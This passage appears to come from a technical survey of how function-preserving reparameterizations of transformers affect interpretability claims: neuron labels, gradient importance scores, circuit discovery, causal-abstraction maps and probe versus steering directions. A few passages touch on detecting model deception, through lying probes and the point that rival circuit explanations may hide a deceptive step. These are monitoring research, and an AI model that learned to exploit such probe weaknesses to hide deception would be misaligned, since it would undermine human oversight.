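The older LayerNorm, used in GPT-2 and BERT, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it does not allow sign flips of individual coordinates. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). If flipping the second sign were allowed, (3, −1) would become (1, 1). But subtracting its mean of 1 gives (2, −2), and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1, −1) again. Flipping both signs works because it also flips the sign of the mean. With explicit gains, LayerNorm therefore allows reordering and one global change of sign.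 Without gains, it also allows every rotation that keeps the vector (1, 1, …, 1) fixed, which is the case van Nierop analyses.

### From the final representation to probabilities

After the last normalization, the model has a final representation h, and each token t in the vocabulary has an output vector u_t. The dot product h·u_t is the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

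For any invertible matrix A, replacing the final representation h with hA and each output vector u_t with A⁻¹u_t leaves every logit the same. For example, A could change each representation (a, b) to (a, a + b), and A⁻¹ would then change each output vector (c, d) to (c − d, d). The logit is still a(c − d) + (a + b)d = ac + bd. But the representations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were perpendicular, become (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The predictions alone therefore don't determine the angle between two final representations.

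Adding the same vector v to every output vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it adds h·v to every logit and softmax is unaffected by a constant added to all the logits. For the same reason, adding an offset that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's scores doesn't change its training loss.

A standard transformer has no matrix that could apply a general A between the last normalization and the output vectors. Its weights can rotate the entire stream, and the gains of the last normalization can stretch single coordinates, but the shear in the example needs an extra matrix.

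| Change | Does the standard architecture allow it? |
|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons or heads of a layer | Yes |
| Rescaling a neuron's activation | ReLU: by positive numbers. Gated: by any number except 0. Plain GELU: generally no |
| Invertible change inside the query–key product | Yes. With rotary encoding, only turning and rescaling each pair |
| Invertible change inside the value–output product | Yes |
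| One change of residual coordinates, LayerNorm with gains | Reordering and one global sign |
| One change of residual coordinates, RMSNorm with gains | Reordering and any signs |
| One change of residual coordinates, RMSNorm with gains absorbed | Any rotation or reflection |
| A different residual rotation at each layer | No, it needs a matrix in every skip connection |
| Invertible change between final representation and output vectors | Only in part. The rest needs a matrix after the last normalization |

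### Two theorems with different answers

In *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, Wang and Wang (2026) prove that the symmetry group of a standard transformer consists "exactly" of reorderings of the heads and changes of coordinates inside the query–key and value–output products. They call this group maximal, although it contains no changes of coordinates in the residual stream. Sweeney also uses the term "maximal" for a group made up only of those residual-stream changes.

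The theorems are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Wang and Wang's group for a full model is a product of separate groups, one per layer. This is correct if the vectors entering and leaving each layer keep their coordinates, but it excludes any coordinate change applied across all layers at once. It also excludes reordering neurons, so "maximal" must refer to the attention weights. Sweeney instead holds the queries, keys, values and neuron activations fixed and changes the coordinates of the residual stream. Sweeney's group is the largest among rotations and reflections that keep the gains as an explicit list.

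Van Nierop counts the redundant dimensions in the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each. The coordinates inside the heads account for 2 × 12 × 12 × 64² = 1,179,648 dimensions, and the single rotation of the stream adds 293,761. Wang and Wang report "over 1.1 million" for a model of about the same size, which matches the count inside the heads. In their tests on GPT-2 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the allowed changes preserved the outputs to machine precision, while other changes produced large errors.

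### What happens when a model is relabeled

Sweeney applied random relabelings of the residual stream to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and BERT. The logits changed by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. When Sweeney flipped the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the logits changed by as much as 105.8.

Relabeling a model's coordinates leaves its outputs unchanged, but anything that refers to those coordinates by number has to be relabeled to match. Sweeney tested this with an adapter, a small set of weight changes that adapts a model to a new task, in this case classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Sweeney trained the adapter on one copy of a model, then installed it in a relabeled copy in three ways.

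| How the adapter moved | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy, TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Relabeled model without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, signs flipped | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen, an adapter with its coordinates in the right order but with the wrong signs did no better than no adapter. Lists of important coordinates have the same problem. In four models, the top ten coordinates by a gradient-based importance score had no indices in common before and after relabeling, but all ten matched once Sweeney mapped them back.

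Signs also matter for inferring an unknown relabeling by running two copies of a model on the same text and pairing the coordinates that correlate most strongly. If the relabeling flipped a coordinate's sign, that coordinate has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, so matching by highest positive correlation misses the pair. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, matching by positive correlation recovered just under half of the pairs, while matching by absolute correlation recovered all of them.

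### Models that training has changed

Sweeney also compared models that compute different functions, and there the result depended on the models' ancestry.

Further training mostly left a model's coordinates in place. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the math model trained from it, 96.2% of coordinates matched the coordinate with the same number, and several pairs of base and chat models reached 100%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math, on every coordinate, but it matched Qwen2-1.5B, a model from the previous generation, on only 0.2%.

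Coordinates with the same number in two models don't necessarily have similar activations. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and the mathematical model, the median coordinate's correlation was only 0.30. An adapter trained on the mathematical model and copied unchanged to Qwen2.5-1.5B raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, but one copied from Qwen2.5-1.5B to the mathematical model raised it only from 0.630 to 0.654. No fitted relabeling of the coordinates did noticeably better in either direction.

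Sweeney fitted the best signed permutation of the entire residual stream from Qwen2-1.5B to the next generation, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it predicted the second model's activations on new text worse than a constant guess would. A general rotation, fitted by Procrustes, did slightly better than the constant. In a smaller pair, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, only 28 of 896 coordinates kept the same partner and sign across encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code.

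Ten of those 28 pairs had opposite signs. To check that the signs were real, Sweeney pushed a coordinate in one model and its partner in the other, and correlated the resulting changes in their logits. With a push of two standard deviations, the average correlation was 0.13 using the fitted sign and −0.11 using the opposite one. The signs therefore carry information, but with correlations this weak, even the best-matched coordinates mostly do different things in the two models.

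Averaging the weights of two models gives a further test, since averaging only makes sense if corresponding weights are in the same places. Sweeney relabeled a copy of Llama-2-7B and briefly trained it on code. Averaging this copy with the original raised the loss by up to 6.14, and correcting both the order and the signs removed the increase. For two small models trained from different random starts, the best correction only reduced the increase from 1.68 to 0.42. Relabeling accounts for much of the difference between those two models, but they aren't the same network in different coordinates.

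Failing to match two models' coordinates is only weak evidence that no relabeling would align them. Sweeney fine-tuned randomly relabeled copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 1,500 steps and used the known relabelings as the correct answer. Directly matching the final models recovered only 60.3% of the coordinates on average. Matching checkpoints two steps apart and chaining the results recovered 91.1%. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, chaining did slightly worse than direct matching because errors in a few links carried through the rest of the chain.

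### The privileged basis

In trained transformers, the individual coordinates of the residual stream look different from randomly chosen directions. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Such a set of special axes is called a privileged basis. It seems to contradict the rotation symmetry, because if every rotation of the residual stream gives an equally good model, the coordinates should look no different from random directions.

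Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers drawn from a bell curve and larger if a few values are extreme. A random rotation mixes many coordinates into each new one, so the new values should roughly follow a bell curve. In a 200-million-parameter model, the kurtosis across the coordinates was far above 3 before they randomly rotated the activations and almost exactly 3 afterward.

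They then tested three explanations.

1. **Normalization.** They trained a model with a version of RMSNorm that has only one gain for all coordinates, so it treats all directions alike. The extreme values remained.
2. **Rounding in the forward pass.** They rotated the trained model's weights. The loss barely changed, by less than it varies between random seeds.
3. **Rounding during training.** They trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It performed as well as the original. The stream now had a kurtosis of about 3, while the extreme values appeared in the rotated coordinates in which the layers did their computing.

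This left the training algorithm, Adam, which Elhage and colleagues blamed only provisionally because they had reached it by elimination. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (10, 1), ordinary gradient descent moves along (10, 1), but Adam moves along (1, 1) on its first step. If we rotate the coordinates before training so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam moves along that axis, which is the direction (10, 1) in the old coordinates, so its path depends on the choice of axes.

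In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model once using Adam and once using gradient descent with momentum. They trained until both runs reached the same loss, which took gradient descent about 16 times as many steps. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam and stayed close to that value with gradient descent. This is strong evidence that Adam causes the high kurtosis in a small model, but it doesn't explain how Adam's steps lead to a few huge coordinates.

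Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found the same dependence inside attention heads. Singh trained two transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each query–key product. They stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%. A change of coordinates that leaves a trained model's outputs unchanged can therefore alter what the model learns in further training. Signed permutations are an exception, because Adam treats all axes and both signs alike.

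The rotational symmetry concerns what a given set of weights computes, so it is compatible with a privileged basis. Training with Adam picks out a set of axes, and a later rotation hides them without changing the outputs. Kurtosis can change under rotation but doesn't change under signed permutations. High kurtosis reflects how the model was trained, since the researcher who measures it didn't choose the axes.

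Newer optimizers may weaken the effect. According to Singh, Muon's steps don't depend on the choice of axes. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) train language models 1.3 to 1.35 times faster than with a common variant of Adam by rotating the gradients before each step. But developers who use Muon often keep Adam for the input and output vectors, which share the stream's coordinates. They should therefore measure kurtosis before assuming that the axes are ordinary.

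In 2026 Guda proposed a different kind of privileged structure, organized around the output vector of the token the model is about to predict. Rotating the residual stream rotates this vector too, so the structure can still be found after a rotation. Guda measured the vector at 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which activations vary most, although random directions in thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Folding the final normalization gains into the output vectors changes their directions, which also changes the angle.

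### What "neuron 17" can mean

"Neuron 17 in layer 5 of this checkpoint responds to French text" is a meaningful claim about one saved set of weights, but the number 17 is a label. After the neurons are renumbered, the claim holds for whichever neuron has neuron 17's original weights. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect the claim, because the neuron's activation stays the same.

Claims about the size or sign of a neuron's activation are meaningful in a plain GELU network, but they need more care in a gated network, where an engineer can turn a strongly positive activation into a weakly negative one without changing the outputs. It is safer to describe what the neuron adds to the residual stream, for instance by saying that its contribution makes French words more likely.

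Coordinate 17 of the residual stream is a different kind of object from neuron 17 of an MLP. If the normalization gains are explicit, we can renumber a residual coordinate or flip its sign without changing the outputs, but we can't mix it with other coordinates. It is therefore meaningful to say that one coordinate's magnitude is twenty times larger than the rest. Once someone absorbs the gains into the neighboring weights and rotates the stream, coordinate 17 can be any direction. To make a claim about it, we then have to specify the axes, such as those in which the developers trained the model.

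If two models come from the same base model, a reasonable first guess is that neurons with the same index correspond. A researcher can check this by changing the neuron in each model and comparing the effects. Between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, a shared index alone is almost no evidence that two neurons correspond.

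## Importance scores and circuits

To explain how a model does a whole task, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on that task. Many use gradients to judge which components matter. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The norm (overall size) of the gradients across an attention head's weights serves as the head's importance score. Training software already computes gradients, so these scores take little extra compute. Engineers also use them to prune models, which means removing the parts that matter least.

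Gradients depend on how the network is parameterized. The toy network from the first section multiplies its input by 3 and then by 2. For an input of 1, increasing the first weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, while increasing the second by the same amount raises it by 0.03, so the second weight seems to matter more. If we rewrite the network with the equivalent weights 1.5 and 4, the output increases are 0.04 and 0.015, and the first weight seems to matter more.

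### Rescaling a head's queries and keys

Multiplying a head's query matrix W_Q by a positive number c and dividing its key matrix W_K by c leaves their product, and so every output, unchanged. It does change the gradients:

1. Adding a small matrix D to the new query matrix gives cW_Q + D = c(W_Q + D/c), which has the same effect as adding D/c to the original matrix.
2. The loss therefore changes only 1/c times as much as it would if we added D to the original, so the query gradient is 1/c times its old size.
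3. By the same argument, the key gradient is c times its old size.

If the two gradients originally had norms q and k, the head's score becomes

S(c) = √(q²/c² + c²k²)

The score is lowest at c = √(q/k), where it equals √(2qk). It has no upper limit, because one of its two terms grows without bound as c increases or approaches zero. Here are two heads, with the second also shown after rescaling.

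| Head | Query gradient | Key gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 10.0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5.0 |
| B with c = 3 | 1 | 12 | 12.0 |

Head A ranks first in the original model and head B in the rewritten one, although the two models give the same output for every input.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of any number of heads. Head A's score can be any number from 9.8 up and head B's any from 4.9 up, so both can reach every value above 9.8. We can pick target scores above that level in any order and solve for the c that gives each head its target. The proof requires that both gradients of every head are nonzero and that we can rescale each head separately, which we can't do with heads that share a key matrix. The proof also covers neurons in gated MLPs. On DistilBERT, a small language model, Kim exactly reversed the ranking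 of the 12 heads in one layer using factors between 0.16 and 4.5, and no logit changed by more than 0.00001.

A similar argument came up earlier in the debate over flat minima. A trained network is in a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly raise the loss, and many researchers took flatness as a sign that a network would do well on new data. Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling the weights can change the measured flatness without changing the function the network computes.

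### How much the rankings change in trained models

Kim ran 66 audits on text classifiers. In each, Kim rescaled the 12 heads of one attention layer by factors from 0.125 to 10, using either the query–key or the value–output pair, and confirmed that no prediction had changed before comparing the gradients. In the median audit, only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. This overlap of 1/3 is barely better than the average of 1/4 expected from picking three heads at random. The medians for GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large were also 1/3.

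Rescaling also affects a private training method that shrinks any example's gradient that exceeds a threshold. Rescaling moved a median of 20.8% of examples across the threshold.

To see whether the rankings matter in practice, Kim ranked all the heads in a model and removed the lowest 15%. The largest of 14 such comparisons used ELECTRA, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, which was 95.18% accurate before pruning. The original and rescaled weights gave lists of 22 heads to remove, with 18 heads in common. Pruning based on the original weights removed every head in the final layer, and accuracy fell to 50.92%, about the same as guessing. Pruning based on the rescaled weights kept two of those heads, and accuracy was 94.84%. The original weights gave the worse result here, so we can't assume that the frame training happens to produce is the right one.

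Rescaling factors from 0.125 to 10 are a stress test, since factors between 0.84 and 1.08 would be enough to equalize the norms of the paired matrices in every head of eight published models. The average overlap on DistilBERT was 0.79 with factors from 0.5 to 2, compared with 0.51 for the widest range. Even these milder factors led to a gap of 17.9 percentage points after pruning a paraphrase-detection model.

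Kim concludes that the variation found in ordinary models is large enough to change which heads a researcher picks. I think this goes a little too far, because even the mildest test used a much wider range than those models need. The audit establishes that raw gradient scores aren't properties of the function, but not that rankings computed on an untouched model are mostly noise. The risk of misleading rankings is greater in compressed models, since several compression tools rescale paired weights to make them easier to store at low precision.

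Kim proposes four replacements for the raw score:

- Remove each head's output and measure how far the logits move.
- Multiply the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient, so that c cancels.
- Rescale each head until its paired matrices have equal norms, and only then compute the gradients.
- Compute the size of the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices, counting only changes that the pair can produce.

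The first three picked the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. Multiplying or equalizing norms corrects for rescaling but not for a general change of coordinates inside a head, which mixes its dimensions. The gradient of the product is unaffected by either change, but it applies only when the loss depends on the product alone, which excludes query–key pairs with rotary encoding.

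Equalizing the norms is a convention, like setting σ to 1 when fitting utilities. It makes the ranking well defined, but Kim warns that pruning by that ranking can still ruin the model.

### Which circuit measurements survive

Researchers often test a component by intervening on it. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt and replace an activation with its value from another prompt, called the donor. In ablation, they replace the activation with zero or with its average over many prompts. They also inspect attention patterns, which show how a head divides its attention among tokens. These measurements differ in which reparameterizations and rescalings leave them unchanged.

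| Measurement | Survives | Does not survive | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | All the changes a standard transformer allows | – | The attention scores stay the same |
| Query–key and value–output products | Changes inside the head | Changes to the residual stream, but we can convert the products by a known rule | The changes inside the head cancel |
| Gradient with respect to a fixed input, such as pixels | Every function-preserving change | – | It depends only on the function |
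| Patching a whole activation | Any invertible change of its coordinates | – | The donor's value changes in the same way |
| Mean ablation | Linear changes and added constants | Nonlinear changes | The average changes in the same way as the activation |
| Zero ablation | Linear changes | Added constants | Zero no longer stands for the same state |
| Patching one coordinate | Renumbering, rescaling and flipping signs | Rotations and other mixing | The coordinate becomes a different direction |
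| Norm of a weight matrix | Renumbering and rotations | Rescaling | The norm grows with the scale |

For a language model, researchers usually take the gradient with respect to a token's vector in the residual stream. That vector is internal to the model, and the gradient changes with the stream's coordinates. Kim's check on an image classifier took the gradient with respect to the input pixels, and the results before and after rescaling were almost identical.

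The toy network's problem with added constants also arises in real models. GPT-2 adds a constant bias vector to each head's values and another to the attention layer's output. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so adding a vector to all its values adds the same vector to its output, whatever the head attends to. An engineer can cancel this addition by adjusting the layer's output bias.

Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit on half of all prompts and 4 on the other half. After the rewrite, it adds 7 or 9 and the output bias subtracts 5. Zeroing the head now lowers the logit by 7 or 9 instead of 2 or 4, so the head seems far more important. Replacing the head's output with its average moves the logit up or down by 1 in both versions. The audit didn't include this change, and Kim's first remedy, removing a head's output, fails under it.

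A measurement that survives a change of frame isn't necessarily a good guide to importance. For example, a head can attend strongly to a token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. As Kim notes, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that attention patterns very different from a model's own could leave its predictions essentially unchanged.

Patching results also depend on the choice of donor. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested 42 components of Qwen3.6-27B with four random assignments of donors to prompts. Significant effects appeared in 21, 19, 15 and 23 components, but only 14 components were significant all four times. Most of the unstable ones were single attention heads. Rewriting the model would not reveal this problem, which lies in the design of the experiment.

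### Comparing layers by the size of their Jacobians

Researchers may also want to know which layer has the most influence on the output. The Jacobian of layer ℓ, J_ℓ, is the matrix of derivatives of the final residual-stream vector with respect to the residual-stream vector at that layer. A Jacobian with a larger norm seems to indicate more influence.

Mazaheri argues that comparing the sizes of Jacobians from different layers is meaningless. Normalization removes the residual stream's scale, so we can multiply the stream after each layer ℓ by its own positive number a_ℓ, scale what the layers add to match, and get the same outputs. This multiplies the Jacobian of the final stream with respect to the stream after layer ℓ by a_final/a_ℓ. Suppose the Jacobians for layers 10 and 30 have sizes 3 and 5. If we double the stream from layer 20 on, the sizes become 6 and 5, so their order reverses.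 Multiplying the entire stream by one number would change neither size.

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20. The logits changed by at most 0.000014, while the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian exactly doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20.

The rewrite needs a multiplier on the skip connections, and standard transformers don't have one. Mazaheri acknowledges this and claims only that the new network computes the same function. The result is therefore a good reason not to treat the size of a Jacobian as a property of the function, but it matters less in practice than Kim's, because nobody will rescale an ordinary model this way by accident.

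One can avoid the problem by multiplying J_ℓ by the activation, applying the model's final normalization and converting the result into scores for words. The factor a_ℓ cancels in the multiplication, and the normalization removes a_final. This readout estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, but it is a poor measure of influence. Mazaheri patched three components that shifted the readout by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of 7.4.

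### Several circuits in one network

Even in a fixed frame, with measurements that no rewrite changes, the data may support several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to try every possible circuit.

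They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly after they had removed the rest of the network, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activation. They found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that might carry it out. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To test a match, they swapped in activations from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches for only two candidate algorithms, with some for each.

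The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, although the search covered only the sparser circuits in each network. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

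These numbers probably overstate the problem for real circuit research. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations will fit. The first search also tested whether a circuit is sufficient on its own, which doesn't show that the intact network relies on it. Some of the matches for a single algorithm may not conflict, since a network can compute the same intermediate value in two places.

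Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring evidence that the excluded components don't matter. In their experiments, choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation can be useful for predicting and controlling a network without being the only one. I find this persuasive for an engineer fixing a particular fault. But if one valid explanation includes a deceptive step and another doesn't, it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model reaches its answers honestly.

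### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

A variable in an algorithm that a language model may implement rarely corresponds to one neuron, so researchers search for a map that converts an activation to new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. Suppose a prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to". An algorithm might first determine whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name. To test this, researchers replace the coordinates for the giver's position with their values from another prompt, convert the activation back and check whether the model outputs the name that the algorithm would. The usual method allows only rotations and reflections as maps.

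Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
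- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, if each input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can assign each activation the values the algorithm would compute for that input. It can also send each swapped combination of values to an activation that produces the right output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

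They found such maps in practice, even for networks that could not do the task. Only the larger models in the Pythia family had learned to answer prompts like the one about Juana and Kristi correctly. But nonlinear maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and reached 100% accuracy on untrained models with random weights. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million parameters, rotations came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete.

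This is again the mistake of choosing too large a group of transformations. Patching a whole activation avoids this problem because it works the same way in all coordinates. To patch only part of an activation, someone must define that part, and an unrestricted map can put its boundary anywhere.

Sutter and colleagues call the theorem's construction a form of extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network and doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data. But the maps in their experiments also worked on test examples they had not been fitted to, so testing on more examples of the same kind isn't a sufficient check. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, however, one algorithm, which simply copied the first input, stayed near 50% accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited size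 of the maps.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable default, but the choice rests on an empirical assumption about how networks store information, and researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find counterexamples.

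*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead researchers, by linking causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researchers are looking for. In one case, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too limited to recover meaningful variables in some of the harder tasks. More flexible linear maps could recover them, but were also more likely to find false ones.

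I think the most useful safeguard is to fit the same type of map to a randomly initialized copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy equally well, the fit is no evidence about what the trained network learned.

### The same circuit in two models

"The same circuit" has an exact meaning when two versions of a model differ only by a known change of coordinates. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, an algorithm that matches the original under interventions also matches the rewritten version, once we translate the interventions into the new coordinates.

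Separately trained models have no such translation between them, but a researcher can still claim that both carry out the same algorithm, meaning that matching interventions have matching effects in both. The claim depends on which algorithms the researcher tested. Suppose algorithms P and Q both fit the first model, while Q and R both fit the second. A researcher who tests only Q will conclude that the models work the same way, but one who tests only P will conclude that they don't. To make a convincing claim, the researcher therefore has to fix the permitted maps in advance, use the same ones for both models, and test rival algorithms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that the maps between a circuit and its simplified description are not unique. It proposes comparing circuits by their representations, which reduce each circuit to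 a single chain of activations, one per layer.

Some narrower comparisons don't require any match between components. Mazaheri gave models a passage and a table that assigned a letter to each of several languages, and asked for the letter of the passage's language. Mazaheri then replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a second prompt, which had a different passage and table. If the model answers with the letter that the first table gives for the second passage's language, the replacement activations carried over the language rather than a finished answer.

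In Qwen3.6-27B, this answer beat the other wrong letters by 7 to 40 percentage points when the patch was 56 to 66% of the way through the layers. In Gemma 4 31B, the gap was 11 to 17 points at 60%. Patches at later layers mostly destroyed the models' ability to do the task. Information about the language therefore becomes usable at a similar relative depth in both models, whatever coordinates each one uses. It is not yet known whether the same kind of circuit carries this information in both, because Mazaheri traced it to attention layers only in Qwen.

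## Probe and steering directions within one model

Researchers also look for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and use them as probes or steering vectors. A probe turns an activation h into a score, w·h + b. A high score might indicate, for example, that the model is lying. Training sets the constant b and the weights w, which are the probe direction. A steering vector v is a displacement that researchers add to h while the model is running, giving h + v, to change what the model does. A common choice for v is the mean difference, which could be the average activation on honest text minus the average on dishonest text.

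In code, a probe direction and a steering vector are both lists of d numbers, so people often compare them or use one in place of the other. But they transform differently when the coordinates change, such as when an engineer multiplies every activation by an invertible matrix A and adjusts the later weights to match.

- The steering vector becomes Av, because A(h + v) = Ah + Av.
- The probe direction becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. Its dot product with the new activation is wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h, so the score stays the same.

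Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out both rules and argue that many studies mix them up. If the engineer also adds a constant vector to every activation, the steering vector doesn't change, and adjusting the bias b corrects the probe.

The product w·v is invariant, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. It is the amount by which steering with v raises the probe's score.

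### What a cosine depends on

Most comparisons of directions use the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling preserve all cosines.

*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) describes the same problem in older work on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Embeddings satisfy the usual training objectives equally well after any invertible change of coordinates, yet researchers ranked embedding methods on tests that used cosines between words. A popular way to raise the test scores was to tune an exponent that rescales the coordinates, which only replaces one solution with another that fits the text equally well.

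The same thing can happen with a probe and a steering vector. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with a mean difference of (1, 1) between honest and dishonest text and variances of 1 and 9 within each class. The standard discriminant probe is (1, 1/9), because it divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance to give noisy coordinates less weight. We then divide the second coordinate by 3.

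| | Original coordinates | Second coordinate divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference v | (1, 1) | (1, 1/3) |
| Variances within each class | 1 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Discriminant probe w | (1, 1/9) | (1, 1/3) |
| Product w·v | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Cosine between w and v | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Every probe score is unchanged, since h₁ + h₂/9 equals h₁ + (1/3)(h₂/3). If we instead multiply the second coordinate by 10, the cosine falls to 0.11.

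A suitable A can give two nonparallel steering vectors, or two nonparallel probes, any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. The cosine between a probe w and a steering vector v is slightly more robust. It keeps its sign because w·v does, but a positive cosine can become any positive number up to 1.

A cosine below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found something other than the difference between class means. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which compares reasoning with memorization, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.85 and both separated the classes almost perfectly. The paper takes the high cosine as a sign that the probe stayed close to simple class statistics. That may be right, but the probe in our example depends only on class means and variances, and its cosine is lower, at 0.78. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*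 (2026) compares five probes for deception and reads cosines well below 1 as "genuinely different directions". The directions do differ in the coordinates used, but the size of the difference depends on that choice of coordinates.

How much this matters depends on where in the network the researcher measures. In the residual stream of a standard transformer, the weights allow only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, so cosines survive. There are three common situations in which they don't:

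- **Inside an attention head.** Queries and keys allow changes that stretch some coordinates more than others, even with rotary encoding. Yao and colleagues' example is KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of the stored keys, based on the cosines between them. Two versions of a model with identical outputs could discard different tokens.
- **Just after normalization.** When an engineer absorbs the normalization gains into the next weights, each coordinate of the normalized vector loses its own factor. Cosines measured at that point change, although the outputs don't.
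- **After preprocessing.** Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. They then have to convert the weights back before comparing them with a steering vector from the raw activations.

Probe training usually penalizes large weights, and Yao and colleagues point out that this penalty depends on lengths. Stretching the coordinates changes those lengths, so a probe retrained afterward may give different scores from the original probe converted to the new coordinates.

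### Turning a probe into a steering vector

A good probe direction can be a bad steering vector even when the coordinates stay fixed. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is a signal plus noise, s + n, and the second is the same noise, n. The probe (1, −1) recovers s perfectly by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Its weights on the two coordinates are equally large, although the second contains no signal. Adding (1, −1) to the activation would change both coordinates, whereas a real increase in the signal changes only the first.

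Stefan Haufe and colleagues dealt with this problem in 2014, in work on brain recordings. Their rule multiplies the probe weights by the covariance matrix of the activations and divides by the variance of the scores:

pattern = Cov(h) w / Var(w·h)

The result is the typical change in activations when the score rises by 1. If s and n both have variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the score's variance is 1. The pattern is then (1, 0), as it should be. In the earlier example, multiplying (1, 1/9) by the variances 1 and 9 gives back the mean difference, (1, 1).

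Haufe's rule, which multiplies a probe by the activation covariance to get a pattern, is valid in any coordinates. When the activations h become Ah, the covariance becomes A Cov(h) Aᵀ. The factor Aᵀ cancels the inverse transpose in the new probe, so the new pattern is A times the old one, which is also how steering vectors transform. Yao and colleagues prove that converting a probe into a steering vector requires extra information. Here the covariance supplies it, so the pattern depends on the texts used to measure the covariance. The pattern also describes a correlation, so moving an activation along it may not cause the behaviour.

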